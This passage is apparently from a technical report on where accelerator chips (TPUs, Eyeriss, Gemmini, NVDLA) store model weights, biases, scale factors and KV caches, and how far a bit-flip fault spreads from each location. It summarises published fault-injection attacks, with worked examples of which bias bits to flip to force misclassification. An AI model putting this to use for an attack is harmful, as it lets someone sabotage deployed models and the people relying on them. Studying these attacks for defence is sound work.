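The TPU 8i has three times as much SRAM as Ironwood, mainly, according to Google, to hold the KV cache. When a language model generates text, it calculates numbers called keys and values for every token in every attention layer. It needs them again for each later token, so the chip stores them in this cache. They are activations, not weights, and depend on the user's text.

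Google's statements about what the on-chip SRAM holds are not quite consistent. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat writes that Google sized the SRAM for the KV cache of reasoning models, but also that the SRAM keeps a model's "active working set" on the chip, which could include weights. Gupta and Mugazambi mention the KV cache for the 8i. For the 8t, they write that 4-bit numbers let larger layers fit in the local buffers. For example, a matrix of 8,192 × 28,672 weights takes 235 MB at 8 bits per weight and 117 MB at 4 bits, so only the 4-bit version fits in the 8t's 128 MB of SRAM.

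The memory sizes suggest that most weights only pass through SRAM. The 8i's SRAM could hold 768 million 4-bit weights, about 0.13% of what its HBM could hold. At full speed, the HBM could refill the SRAM in 45 microseconds. The 1,024 chips in a pod have 393 GB of SRAM between them, enough for almost 800 billion 4-bit weights, so a large model could fit in SRAM if Google spread it over the whole pod. But this would leave little room for the KV cache, and Google does not describe such an arrangement.

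A long KV cache doesn't fit in SRAM either. Suppose a model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token. It needs 164 kB per token, so one 8i could hold about 2,300 tokens in SRAM, and eight chips sharing the cache could hold about 19,000. Developers of larger models aim for contexts of a million tokens. Tom's Hardware describes KV caches as only partly in SRAM, with the rest in HBM.

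Most likely, the SRAM keeps part of the KV cache for some time, while weights arrive from HBM in pieces and are soon replaced by others. In that case, an attacker who read the 8i's SRAM would learn more about users' conversations than about the model, and would have to read the HBM to get all the weights.

In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8i Max, which puts two 8i chips in one package and doubles the SRAM to 768 MB. Its HBM capacity seems to be only a third more than a single 8i's, at 384 GB, according to a Network World figure cited in Infobae's *Google presentó un chip de IA que protege los datos confidenciales* (2026).

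### Protection in current TPUs

Google describes the security of its newer TPUs mostly at the level of the whole system. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) covers a service that runs Gemini models on private data from users' phones. The service's "hardened TPU platform", available since the Trillium generation, runs only software that has passed attestation, a cryptographic check of what a machine is running, and nobody can log in to these machines to run commands. The service also uses memory encryption and an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the memory that attached devices can reach. The document does not specify whether the encryption covers the TPU's HBM.

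Even with encrypted HBM, the data must be readable at some point inside the chip. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review of the system by the security company NCC Group for Google, reports that methods for computing on encrypted data are still far too slow for AI inference. Users therefore have to trust the company that makes the hardware. The reviewers found strong protection against a single malicious employee but none against Google acting as an organisation, which they consider unavoidable.

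Google plans to sell similar protection to cloud customers with the TPU 8tx, which combines the 8t chip with an AMD host processor. AMD says that model weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the accelerator. While the accelerator is running, AMD promises only "hardware isolation", which may keep other software out without encrypting the HBM. Infobae reports that a Google vice-president told Network World that customers can attest the whole system remotely, but Tom's Hardware found no published details of how this works. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to its confidential virtual machines.

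Google offers the 8t and 8i with "bare metal" access, where no virtualisation layer separates the customer's software from the machine. Vahdat (2026) writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that customers can now also install TPUs in their own data centres. These customers control the host and the building, which matters if the weights belong to another company.

Google's descriptions of the 8t and 8i omit several details that an attacker or a defender would want: the sizes of the accumulators and of any queue between the HBM and the array, which memories have error correction, how the compiler divides the SRAM between weights and KV cache, and how it arranges a model in HBM. ServeTheHome reports that the chips test themselves for faulty parts during idle cycles, but such tests check for broken circuits rather than altered data.

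### Table of locations

The times for the FIFO, the array and the accumulators are for layers like the worked example.

| Location | Size | Contents | How long a value stays | What writes to it | Documented protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First TPU** | | | | | |
| Host memory | 256 GiB per server | model, compiled program, inputs and outputs | as long as the host software keeps it | host software; the TPU (outputs) | SECDED |
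| Instruction stream | 12 bytes per matrix instruction | operations, addresses and lengths | until the instruction finishes; the compiled program stays on the host | user-space driver | none described for the PCIe link |
| Weight Memory (DRAM) | 8 GiB | weights of many models | until the driver replaces the model | user-space driver | SECDED |
| Weight FIFO | 256 KiB (four tiles) | the next tiles of weights | microseconds | Read_Weights | SECDED if it is SRAM |
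| Array | 128 KiB (two tiles) | the current tile and the next | about a microsecond in use | Weight FIFO | none described for registers |
| Unified Buffer (SRAM) | 24 MiB | feature maps | until the layers that need it finish | DMA from the host; Activate | SECDED |
| Accumulators | 4 MiB | 32-bit partial sums | a few microseconds | the array | SECDED if they are SRAM |
| **TPU 8t and 8i** | | | | | |
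| HBM | 216 GB (8t), 288 GB (8i) | weights, feature maps, KV cache | weights: as long as the model is loaded | host and TPU; on the 8t, also network cards and storage | error correction and encryption not specified |
| Vmem (SRAM) | 128 MB (8t), 384 MB (8i) | part of the KV cache, feature maps, weights in passing | weights: probably microseconds; KV cache: longer | the compiled program | error correction not specified |

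## Where the data sits in an Eyeriss-style accelerator

Each PE in Eyeriss, MIT's research chip, can store a few hundred values, while a PE in the first TPU has room for two weights. One weight can therefore sit in dozens of Eyeriss PEs at once. Eyeriss also has a much smaller on-chip buffer than the TPU, so it writes each layer's feature map to off-chip memory and reads it back for the next layer.

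The designers chose this arrangement to save energy. In *Eyeriss*, a 2016 paper on the dataflow, Chen, Emer and Sze point out that weight-stationary and output-stationary arrays each save energy on one kind of data but lose some of that saving on the others. Their row-stationary dataflow keeps all three kinds of data (weights, inputs and partial sums) in the PEs. In their simulations of AlexNet's convolution layers, the other dataflows used 1.4 to 2.5 times as much energy as row-stationary.

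### From one PE to a block of PEs

A PE takes one row of a filter and one row of the input, and slides the first along the second. With the filter row 2, −1, 3 and the input row 4, 5, 1, 0, 2, it computes three sums:

```
2×4 − 1×5 + 3×1 = 6
2×5 − 1×1 + 3×0 = 9
2×1 − 1×0 + 3×2 = 8
```

The three weights stay in the PE throughout. Between sums, the PE drops the oldest input and loads a new one, so it does nine multiplications after loading only eight values. The results are partial sums because a 3 × 3 filter has two more rows.

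Two more PEs handle those rows, and the three stand in a column. Further columns compute further rows of the output. For a 3 × 3 filter and a 5 × 5 input, the block looks like this, with rows and columns numbered from zero:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE row 0 | filter row 0, input row 0 | filter row 0, input row 1 | filter row 0, input row 2 |
| PE row 1 | filter row 1, input row 1 | filter row 1, input row 2 | filter row 1, input row 3 |
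| PE row 2 | filter row 2, input row 2 | filter row 2, input row 3 | filter row 2, input row 4 |
| Sum of the column | output row 0 | output row 1 | output row 2 |

The PEs in each row of the block share a filter row, and the PEs on each diagonal share an input row, as with input row 2. Partial sums move up each column and add up to one row of the output. The designers call this block a PE set. It has one row of PEs for each filter row and one column for each output row.

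The real array has 12 rows and 14 columns, and few sets fit it exactly. *DNN Accelerator Architectures (cont.)* (Emer, Sze and Chen, 2019) gives two examples from AlexNet. In the third to fifth layers, a set is 3 PEs tall and 13 wide, so four fit in the array. In the second layer, a set is 5 PEs tall and 27 wide, so the chip splits it into pieces 14 and 13 columns wide and stacks one above the other.

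### Multicast networks

In the first TPU, values reach a PE by passing through its neighbours. Chen, Krishna and colleagues (2016) say in *Eyeriss*, a short paper on the chip, that such fixed links would not suit Eyeriss. The sets change shape from layer to layer, so any PE may need any value at some point.

Eyeriss delivers weights and inputs over buses. One vertical bus connects to 12 horizontal buses, each serving the 14 PEs in its row. Before a layer starts, the chip gives every horizontal bus and every PE an ID, and PEs that need the same data get the same ID. Each value leaves the on-chip buffer with a tag, and small controllers let it through only where the tag matches the ID. Once all its destinations are ready, the value reaches them in a single clock cycle. Weights, inputs and partial sums have separate networks.

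This spatial array is only loosely systolic, because only the partial sums move from neighbour to neighbour and each PE controls its own progress. Chen, Emer and Sze call the weight-stationary array in their comparison "systolic".

The IDs are part of a configuration that stays fixed for a whole layer. The chip loads this configuration through a scan chain, a string of registers filled one bit at a time. An altered ID would send correct weights to the wrong PEs, much as a wrong address in the TPU's instructions would pair weights with the wrong activations. The configuration also selects which 16 bits of each 32-bit product the PEs keep. Shifting that selection by one bit would double or halve the products without changing any stored weight.

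### The memories on the chip

Chen, in *Eyeriss*, the longer 2017 article on the chip, gives the size of each memory. All values are 16 bits wide.

| Location | Size | Contents | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight scratchpad | 224 values per PE | filter rows | SRAM |
| Input scratchpad | 12 values per PE | the inputs now under the filter | registers |
| Partial-sum scratchpad | 24 values per PE | unfinished outputs | registers |
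| Global buffer, 25 banks | 100 kB | inputs and partial sums | SRAM |
| Global buffer, 2 banks | 8 kB | weights for the next pass | SRAM |

The weight scratchpads in the 168 PEs hold a total of 37,632 values, or about 75 kB. The scratchpads take up nearly half of the chip's core, about 2.5 times the area of the global buffer, although they hold less data than the buffer. The multipliers and adders take up 7.4% of the core.

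Layers need different proportions of space for inputs and partial sums, so the configuration assigns each of the 25 banks entirely to one or the other. The dataflow does not require the other 8 kB, which holds weights. It was added because the link to the DRAM was too slow to supply weights on demand, and the chip uses it to load the next set of weights while the array works on the current one.

These memories appear to have no error correction. A 16-bit scratchpad word holds exactly one 16-bit value and a 64-bit buffer word holds exactly four, which leaves no room for check bits. That would be normal for a research chip, but the memories themselves would not detect a flipped bit.

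Each PE also has a 12-bit memory that records which inputs in its scratchpad are zero. When an input is zero, the PE skips the weight read and the multiplication, which reduces its power use by 45%. If an error marked a non-zero input as zero, the PE would presumably leave that input out of its sums. Skipping zeros also makes power use depend on the data. Chen measured lower power in AlexNet's deeper layers, where more inputs are zero, so someone who measures the chip's power could learn roughly how many zeros a layer receives.

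### Processing passes

A PE can alternate between several filter rows. Four numbers describe how much of a layer the array processes at once. The letters p and r have different meanings here than in the earlier formulas.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | number of filters that share a PE |
| q | number of input channels that share a PE |
| r | number of PE sets working on different channels |
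| t | number of PE sets working on different filters |

The scratchpad sizes limit p, the number of filters a PE handles at once, and q, the number of channels. For filters S weights wide, a PE stores p × q × S weights, q × S inputs and p partial sums. With S = 3, the 12-entry input scratchpad holds at most four channels. The 24-entry partial-sum scratchpad has room for 24 filters, but with four channels each filter needs 12 weights, so the 224-entry weight scratchpad holds only 18 filters.

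The whole array handles q × r channels of p × t filters in one processing pass. During a pass, it reads each input from the global buffer once and returns each partial sum to the buffer once. Most layers need hundreds or thousands of passes, but Chen explains the schedule with an invented layer that needs only eight. This layer has six channels, eight filters and four input feature maps, one per image. Each pass covers three channels, four filters and two feature maps, so the layer needs 6/3 × 8/4 × 4/2 = 8 passes.

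| Pass | Images | Channels | Filters | Partial sums afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | half done |
| 2 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 5–8 | half done |
| 3 | 1–2 | 4–6 | 1–4 | finished |
| 4 | 1–2 | 4–6 | 5–8 | finished |
| 5–8 | 3–4 | same order as passes 1–4 | same order as passes 1–4 | same as passes 1–4 |

The chip reads each group of inputs from DRAM once and uses it in two consecutive passes. This requires the global buffer to hold the partial sums of all eight output channels. The array reads each weight from DRAM once every four passes, so the weights of pass 1, for example, are replaced by others and read again in pass 5.

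An error that occurs in a weight in the array during pass 1 can therefore affect images 1 and 2, but not images 3 and 4, which use a newly loaded copy. An error in the DRAM copy affects all four images, because the chip loads the weight from there for both passes.

### The worked layer on Eyeriss and on the TPU

The layer from the earlier sections has 64 input channels, 128 filters of 3 × 3, and a 28 × 28 output. Its PE set is 3 tall and 28 wide, so the chip has to split it into two halves of 14 columns. Two complete sets fill the array exactly. The mapping p = 16, q = 4, r = 1 and t = 2 fits all the scratchpads, although the designers' optimiser, which accounts for the energy each memory uses, might select a different one. With this mapping, a pass covers 4 channels and 32 filters, and the layer takes 64 passes per image.

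The example weight, in filter 10, channel 40, filter row 1 and column 2, goes to all 28 PEs that handle filter row 1 for that filter, one for each output row. If the first set occupies the top six rows of the array, the copies are in all 14 PEs of row 1 and all 14 PEs of row 4. As on the TPU, anyone who knows the configuration can work out these locations.

In this mapping, each PE holds 192 weights and uses each one 28 times, so it performs 5,376 multiplications per pass. At one multiplication per cycle and 200 MHz, a pass takes about 27 microseconds, excluding the time to load data.

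| | First TPU | Eyeriss |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the example weight in the array | 1 | 28 |
| Outputs that use each copy, per image | 784 | 28 |
| Time a copy is in use | 1.1 µs | 27 µs |
| Time from a partial sum's first storage to its last addition | 2.2 µs | about 400 µs |
| Width of a partial sum | 32 bits | 16 bits |
| Feature maps between layers | on the chip | off-chip memory |

A bit flip in one Eyeriss scratchpad therefore affects at most 28 outputs, all in one row of one channel. A flip partway through the pass affects fewer, because the PE computes the row in order. To affect all 784 outputs with one change, an attacker would have to alter the weight before the network copies it, either in the DRAM, on the way to the chip, or in the 8 kB of preloaded weights.

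Eyeriss and the TPU both soon replace the weights in their arrays. A copy of a weight stays in the Eyeriss array about 24 times as long as in the TPU's, because each Eyeriss PE cycles through 192 weights and runs on a slower clock. An attacker therefore has more time to corrupt a particular copy on Eyeriss, but the effect is smaller because each copy is used for fewer outputs.

Partial sums last much longer. In this mapping, the sums for 32 output channels occupy 50,176 bytes, or 13 of the 25 banks, and need 16 passes to cover all the input channels. They move between the global buffer and the PEs in every pass. An error in one partial sum changes only one output of the layer, but an attacker has about 400 microseconds to cause it.

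### Compressed feature maps in DRAM

An attacker who can access only the DRAM finds both weights and activations on Eyeriss, but finds weights and no activations on the first TPU. Chen reports that AlexNet's convolution layers move 15.4 MB between the Eyeriss chip and its DRAM for four images. The layers' weights take up 4.6 MB, so much of the remaining traffic is feature maps.

Eyeriss compresses these feature maps, except for the input to the first layer, and leaves the weights uncompressed. ReLU produces many zeros. In AlexNet, they make up almost 40% of the second layer's inputs, rising to around 75% of the fifth layer's. The chip therefore stores a feature map as pairs of numbers, each consisting of a run and a level. The run is a 5-bit count of up to 31 zeros, and the level is the 16-bit value that follows them. Three pairs fill 63 bits of a 64-bit word, and the last bit marks whether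 the word is the final one. This run-length coding reduces the DRAM traffic for feature maps by nearly 30% in the first layer and nearly 75% in the fifth. A decoder on the chip restores the zeros before the values enter the global buffer.

For example, the values 0, 0, 12, 0, 0, 0, 7, 5 become three pairs:

(2, 12) (3, 7) (0, 5)

If a bit flips in the level 12, the decoder restores one wrong activation and seven correct ones. But if the lowest bit of the first run flips, the 2 becomes a 3, and the decoder produces 0, 0, 0, 12, 0, 0, 0, 7, 5. Every value from the 12 onwards is one place too late. Flipping the highest bit of the same run would move them by 16 places. The pairs contain no positions, so the decoder cannot correct the shift before the end of the code. An error in the bit that marks the final word could also truncate the feature map.

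This is an inference from the format, not an experimental result. It relies on the fact that hardware has to read such variable-length formats in sequence, which Chen and colleagues confirm in their work on Eyeriss v2. The amount of damage would depend on how often the encoder starts a new code and how well the network copes with a shifted feature map. A checksum over the stored data would catch the change, but a check for implausibly large activations would not, since all the values are still ordinary.

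Compression also affects confidentiality. The length of a compressed feature map depends on how many zeros it contains, and therefore on the image. Someone who can measure only how much data crosses the memory bus could still learn something about the activations.

### What changes in Eyeriss v2

The second version of the design has 192 PEs in 16 clusters, each with its own 12 kB share of the global buffer. Chen and colleagues tested it in detailed simulations of the chip's layout. It uses 8-bit weights and activations and 20-bit partial sums, and it changes where several kinds of data are stored:

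| | Original Eyeriss | Eyeriss v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | DRAM, global buffer, scratchpads | DRAM, then directly to the scratchpads |
| Inputs | pass through the global buffer | global buffer, or directly to the PEs |
| Finished outputs | return to the global buffer, then DRAM | go directly off the chip |
| Compressed data | feature maps, only in DRAM | weights and feature maps, all the way into the PEs |

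The global buffer of Eyeriss v2 holds no weights, so an attacker with access only to that buffer could not read or alter them there. The scratchpads now store positions as well as values. Each entry combines an 8-bit value with a 4-bit count of the zeros before it. A separate scratchpad stores the address where each column of weights, or each segment of inputs, begins.

These addresses should limit the damage from a wrong count. The PE looks up a new starting point for every column, so a shift should end with the column where it began. But a bit flip can also corrupt an address. In an example from Chen and colleagues, column 1 occupies entries 2 to 4 and column 2 starts at entry 5. If one flipped bit turned that 5 into a 4, the PE would treat the last weight of column 1 as the first weight of column 2 and multiply it by the wrong input. When a layer has few zeros, the PE can take uncompressed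 data instead. It then ignores the addresses and sets the counts to zero, which removes this weakness for that layer.

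## Where biases and scale factors are stored, and what changing one does

A layer's biases and scale factors take up very little memory, and they often reach the arithmetic units by a different path from the weights. The layer in the worked example has 128 32-bit biases, which occupy 512 bytes, while its weights occupy 73,728 bytes. Each bias is used in computing 784 outputs, the same number as each weight. Changing the bias b[m] by d shifts the sum behind every output of channel m by d, whatever the input. Changing a weight has a less uniform effect, because the change makes no difference wherever the weight multiplies a zero.

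### Biases in Gemmini and NVDLA

Gemmini, the open-source generator from Berkeley, computes C = A·B + D, where A contains the activations, B the weights, and D any values to be added. In weight-stationary mode, the array can read D alongside the activations, but only as 8-bit numbers. According to the Gemmini documentation, this is usually too narrow, so programmers set D to zero and add these values in the 32-bit accumulators instead. The DMA engine can copy biases from main memory directly into the accumulators before the multiplication starts, and the array then adds its partial sums to them.

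The biases bypass the scratchpad, Gemmini's on-chip buffer for weights and activations. The bias matrix D takes up as many accumulator rows as the output matrix C, so each of the layer's 100,352 outputs starts from its own copy of a bias. Flipping a bit in one of these copies changes one output, while flipping a bit of the original bias in main memory changes all 784 outputs of its channel.

An incorrect instruction can also overwrite the biases in the accumulators. One bit of each accumulator address controls whether a new result is added to the stored value or replaces it. If that bit were wrong during the first tile's pass, the partial sums would replace the biases, and the layer would run without them.

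NVDLA, Nvidia's open design, adds biases after accumulation, in a separate unit called the single data point processor (SDP). Weights and activations go through a 512 KB convolution buffer, and the accumulator adds up their products in 34 bits and limits the result to 32 before the SDP adds the bias. According to NVDLA's *Unit Description*, a single bias for the whole layer comes from a configuration register, while biases that differ by channel or by output come from memory through the SDP's own read channels. In the usual case of one bias per channel, the SDP holds each value while it processes that channel's outputs, then moves on to the next.

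An attacker who could reach only the convolution buffer could therefore alter weights but not biases. For integer networks, NVDLA stores each bias in one or two bytes instead of the 32-bit scheme's four, so the worked layer's biases take up 128 or 256 bytes.

How biases enter the computation is less clear for the first TPU and Eyeriss. None of the five main TPU instructions that Jouppi and colleagues describe is specifically for biases. The TPU could load them into the accumulators first, as Gemmini does, or add them during the Activate instruction. Software could also store them as an extra row of the weight matrix and multiply that row by an activation that is always 1. Chen's list of Eyeriss's on-chip memories includes none reserved for biases. Eyeriss might use them as the starting values of the partial sums, which would make them 16 bits wide. These possibilities are guesses based on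 the rest of each design.

### Folding batch normalisation into the weights

The biases in a deployed network are often not the ones that training produced. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which keeps each channel's values in a steady range during training. It subtracts the channel's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies by a trained number γ and adds another, β. During inference all four are constants, so software can merge them into the layer before it:

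```
new weight = w × γ/σ
new bias   = β + (b − μ) × γ/σ
```

For example, with γ = 1.5, σ = 0.5, μ = 2 and β = 0.1, the ratio γ/σ is 3, so a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.6 and a bias of 0 becomes −5.9. Many networks omit the bias in layers that have batch normalisation, so the bias may exist only because batch normalisation was folded into the layer. It then contains the correction for the channel's mean, which the following layers depend on.

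NVDLA can also keep the normalisation separate from the weights. The SDP stores two numbers for each channel, one to add and one to multiply by, and software can merge the bias into the first. At two bytes per number, these pairs take up 512 bytes for the worked layer. The multiplier is another target, because an error in it rescales a whole channel. If software folds the normalisation into the weights instead, that multiplier is not stored separately.

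### Where the scale factors are

The constant that brings each finished sum back to 8 bits, or conversion factor, combines the scales of three arrays:

conversion factor = input scale × weight scale / output scale

With an input scale of 0.02, a weight scale of 0.001 and an output scale of 0.04, the factor is 0.0005.

Gemmini receives this factor as a 32-bit floating-point number inside a configuration instruction, so the factor is part of the program rather than the stored weights. One factor can apply to all 100,352 outputs of the layer. If the factor is 0.0005, flipping its lowest exponent bit doubles every result before rounding and clipping. Flipping its top exponent bit multiplies the factor by 2^128, so every positive sum is clipped to the maximum output value.

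NVDLA's *Hardware Architectural Specification* allows a scale factor to come from a register if it is the same throughout, or from memory if it differs by channel or by value. The table compares the possible targets in the worked layer.

| Value | Number in the layer | Size | Outputs that depend on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, 8 bits | 73,728 | 73,728 bytes | up to 784 |
| Bias, 32 bits | 128 | 512 bytes | 784 |
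| Scale factor per channel, 32 bits | 128 | 512 bytes | 784 |
| Scale factor for the layer, 32 bits | 1 | 4 bytes | 100,352 |

### How clipping limits the damage

A single bit flip can change a 32-bit bias by far more than it can change an 8-bit weight. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by 128, so with the maximum activation of 127, the sum changes by 128 × 127 = 16,256. Flipping bit 14 of a bias changes the sum by 16,384, so flipping any of the top 18 bits of a bias changes the sum by more than any single flip in a weight can.

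Much of that extra range has no effect on the output. A signed 8-bit output can't go above 127 or below −128, and ReLU raises the lower limit to zero. With the conversion factor of 0.0005, flipping a bias bit from 0 to 1 has these effects:

| Bit | Change in the sum | Change in the output before clipping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 512 | 0.26 | some outputs round up by 1 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4.1 | small shift |
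| 16 | 65,536 | 32.8 | large shift |
| 18 | 262,144 | 131 | outputs that were between 0 and 127 become 127 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524 | almost the same as bit 18 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 536,871 | all outputs become 127 |

Without clipping, flipping bit 20 would shift the channel's outputs by 524 steps. Clipping caps them at 127, so an output that started at 30 rises by only 97. This limits the error in each output, but every output in the channel is now 127, so the channel no longer carries any information about the image. A large downward change sets every output to zero, which also removes the information.

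### The single bias attack

*Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei et al., 2017) introduced an attack that changes only one bias. The simplest version targets the last layer of a classifier, which computes a score for each class. The classifier then picks the class with the highest score. If an image's highest score is 7.2 for "cat" and its score for "ship" is 1.5, raising the "ship" bias by more than 5.7 makes the network answer "ship". The same change works on every other image where "ship" trails the highest score by less than the amount added.

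The attack can also target a hidden layer, but the change then has to pass through the weights that follow. Alam, Bag and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications*, derived the conditions for both cases in a network with one hidden layer. If the correct class leads another by a gap g, a rise of δ in a hidden value changes the answer when

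δ × (weight to the other class − weight to the correct class) > g

Because the gap is 5.7 and the two weights differ by 0.3, δ must exceed 19. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) note in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* that the hidden-layer version needs ReLU and a severe change to the bias. ReLU passes on a large positive value in full, whereas the output of an older function such as the sigmoid never goes above 1.

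Liu and colleagues also proposed a gradient descent attack, which makes small changes to many weights. It chooses the changes using gradients, which measure how strongly each parameter affects the chosen class, and then undoes as many of them as it can. According to Dumont and colleagues, it alters on the order of a thousand parameters, depending on the layer, compared with one for the single bias attack.

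Changing a bias is much less selective than changing a weight. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fault Sneaking Attack* on the last layer (2,000 weights and 10 biases) of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They tried to make the network give chosen wrong answers for a set of images by changing either only weights or only biases.

| Images to misclassify | Weights changed | Biases changed |
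|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236 | 2 |
| 2 | 458 | 4 |
| 4 | 715 | failed |
| 8 | 1,644 | failed |

Bias changes fail for larger sets of images because they add the same amounts to every image's scores. If two images have similar scores but the attacker wants different answers for them, there may be no set of ten biases that produces both. A weight change can separate the images because its effect depends on the activations.

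This also makes bias attacks easier to notice, since they can change the answers to many images the attacker was not targeting. When Zhao and colleagues changed both weights and biases to make the network misclassify one image, its accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on the digits and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Zhao and colleagues report that the work of Liu and colleagues caused losses of 3.86 and 2.35 points in the best case, but do not specify which of the two attacks was used.

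The main objection to the original result is that Liu and colleagues only simulated it. They mentioned lasers and Rowhammer as possible methods but used neither. They also used full-precision floating-point networks, where a parameter can take enormous values. Dumont and colleagues used a laser to set chosen bits in a microcontroller's flash memory, but they did not attack a network's biases that way.

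### Does the attack work on quantised hardware?

The last-layer attack should still work if the biases have 32 bits. With an output scale of 0.1, the earlier "cat" score of 7.2 becomes 72 and the "ship" score of 1.5 becomes 15. One unit of the bias is worth 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002. Flipping bit 19 of the "ship" bias from 0 to 1 therefore adds 10.5 to the score, or 105 steps, and "ship" wins with 120. Flipping bit 20 would add 210 steps and the score would clip at 127, but "ship" would still win. Clipping protects a classifier here only if the correct class is also at the maximum.

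The hidden-layer attack is weaker because the 8-bit limit caps ReLU's output, which otherwise has no maximum. At an output scale of 0.04, a hidden value can rise by at most 127 × 0.04 = 5.08. The example above needs a rise of 19, so it would fail no matter how much the bias changed. Raising a convolution channel's bias could do more damage than raising this single value, because all the channel's outputs rise together.

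Alam and colleagues found an integer network in which even the last-layer attack fails. The network computes part of the AES encryption standard and has 8 inputs, 128 hidden values and 256 outputs. They tried every possible wrong value of every parameter, one at a time, with every input. Of about 264 million combinations, 6,978 gave a wrong answer. Changes to weights caused 6,957 of these, and changes to hidden-layer biases caused the other 21. No change to an output-layer bias caused a wrong answer.

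The narrow parameters probably explain this. The total is about 30 wrong values per parameter, or roughly five bits each, so a bias could not change enough to close the gap between two scores. Per combination tried, the hidden-layer biases were about as sensitive as the weights. This suggests that much of the danger of changing a bias comes from its extra width, and that the result is weak evidence about hardware with 32-bit biases.

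### Recent measurements

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025), which also analyzes biases, notes that most research on bit flips has concentrated on weights. The clearest direct comparison of the two is in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024), which studied accidental flips, such as those caused by radiation, by injecting faults into a network that labels every pixel of an image. In the version with 8-bit weights, weight flips had little effect outside the first layer. Bias flips above bit 16 caused significant errors on average, those below bit 13 caused very few, and those below bit 9 caused none.

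These thresholds are close to those in the worked example, although the network's conversion factors may differ. The study also confirms that, because of clipping, flipping a higher bit makes no further difference once a flip is large enough to cause an error.

In language models, the small tensors kept at high precision often hold floating-point numbers such as scale factors and normalisation parameters. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, show that quantisation concentrates vulnerability to bit flips in these tensors, because they keep their precision when the rest of the model is reduced to a few bits. Their attack, CoarseHammer, targets these tensors and can use a flip in any bit. It does not need parameter values, gradients or data.

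With ideal placement of the flips, CoarseHammer reduced each of ten models, including four language models, to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips. In simulated DRAM where only one bit in 100 million can be flipped, or about 86 bits per gibibyte, the attack succeeded in up to 84% of runs on convolutional networks, while three earlier attacks never succeeded. These results do not separate biases from scale factors, but they weaken the assumption that an attacker must know the model well to do serious damage with few flips.

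The number of weights that one bit flip changes depends on the storage format. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) simulated single bit flips in the stored data of one weight matrix in Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. A flip changed one weight without quantisation and 70 with AWQ, a common method in which groups of weights share a scale. A flip in a single stored weight could not change 70 weights, so the flipped bit was presumably in shared data such as a scale.

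Formats that rebuild weights from stored seeds can spread an error much further. In two such formats, a simulated fault that carried over into later blocks changed 43.56% of the matrix (S-Quant) and 99.99% (Seed-Q).

### When a bias is the better target

A bias is the better target for an attacker who can choose where an error occurs and wants a broad effect, such as disabling a channel or making a classifier favour one class. It has more bits that cause large changes, and the effect doesn't depend on the input. Weights are better for an attacker who wants wrong answers on a few images and normal behaviour on the rest. They may also be the only useful target where the biases are narrow, as in the network that Alam and colleagues tested.

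An attacker who can't choose which bits flip will rarely hit a bias. With one-byte weights and four-byte biases, about one random flip in 145 in the worked layer's parameters would land in a bias. The chance is even lower in AlexNet, because it has about 42 kB of biases and 61 MB of weights. However, the CoarseHammer results show that small size offers little protection if the attacker can influence where the data sits in memory.

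Biases are few enough that protecting them takes little extra memory. Two spare copies of the worked layer's biases would take up 1,024 bytes, or 1.4% of the layer. Unused bits could also help reveal errors. The largest biases in the segmentation network were around 2^17, so most of the higher bits only repeat the sign, and a bit that differs from the rest would reveal an error. But a check that covers only the weights misses changes to the biases and scale factors, because the biases may be in a separate array and the scale factors may be in the program.

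## How far an error spreads from each memory location

The damage from a wrong value depends on how many outputs the chip computes with it, how much each output changes, and how long the wrong copy lasts before a correct one replaces it. These factors can differ greatly between a weight's copy in off-chip memory and its copy in the array.

### The worked layer on the first TPU

The example weight multiplies padding zeros at 28 of its 784 positions, so an error in it can change at most 756 outputs, all in channel 10. ReLU lowers the number further by turning many activations into zeros. If 40% of the activations were zero, about 450 outputs would change.

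A wrong activation spreads across channels. As a 3 × 3 filter slides over the image, it covers each input value nine times, or six times at an edge and four in a corner. In a layer with 128 filters, an activation away from the border therefore goes into 9 × 128 = 1,152 outputs. The error ends with that image because the next one brings new activations.

A partial sum belongs to a single output. The table compares these cases, using the three-tile mapping of the worked example.

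| Location of the error | Outputs it can change per image | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in Weight Memory | 756, in one channel | every image until the driver reloads the model |
| Weight in the array | up to 756, in one channel | one pass, which may cover a whole batch |
| Activation in the Unified Buffer | up to 1,152, in all 128 channels | one image |
| Activation moving along a row of PEs | up to 128, at one position | less than a microsecond |
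| Partial sum in the accumulators | 1 | one image |
| Permanently faulty weight register in one PE | up to 783, in one channel | every image, for the life of the chip |

If a weight in the array flips partway through a pass, the error affects only the remaining outputs, which is half of them on average if the flip happens at a random moment. An error in the Weight Memory copy persists across passes, so a chip that processes 1,000 images a second would use the wrong weight for 86 million images in a day.

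### The size of the error

An error that reaches many outputs may change each of them only slightly. Suppose sums are multiplied by 0.0005 to convert them to 8-bit outputs, as in the section on biases. Flipping bit 6 of a weight changes the weight by 64. If the activation is 100, the sum changes by 6,400 and the output by about 3 steps out of 127. Flipping bit 6 of an activation changes the sum by only 1,280 if the weight is 20, which changes the output by less than one step. Flipping bit 20 of a partial sum affects just one output, but changes it by 524 steps before clipping.

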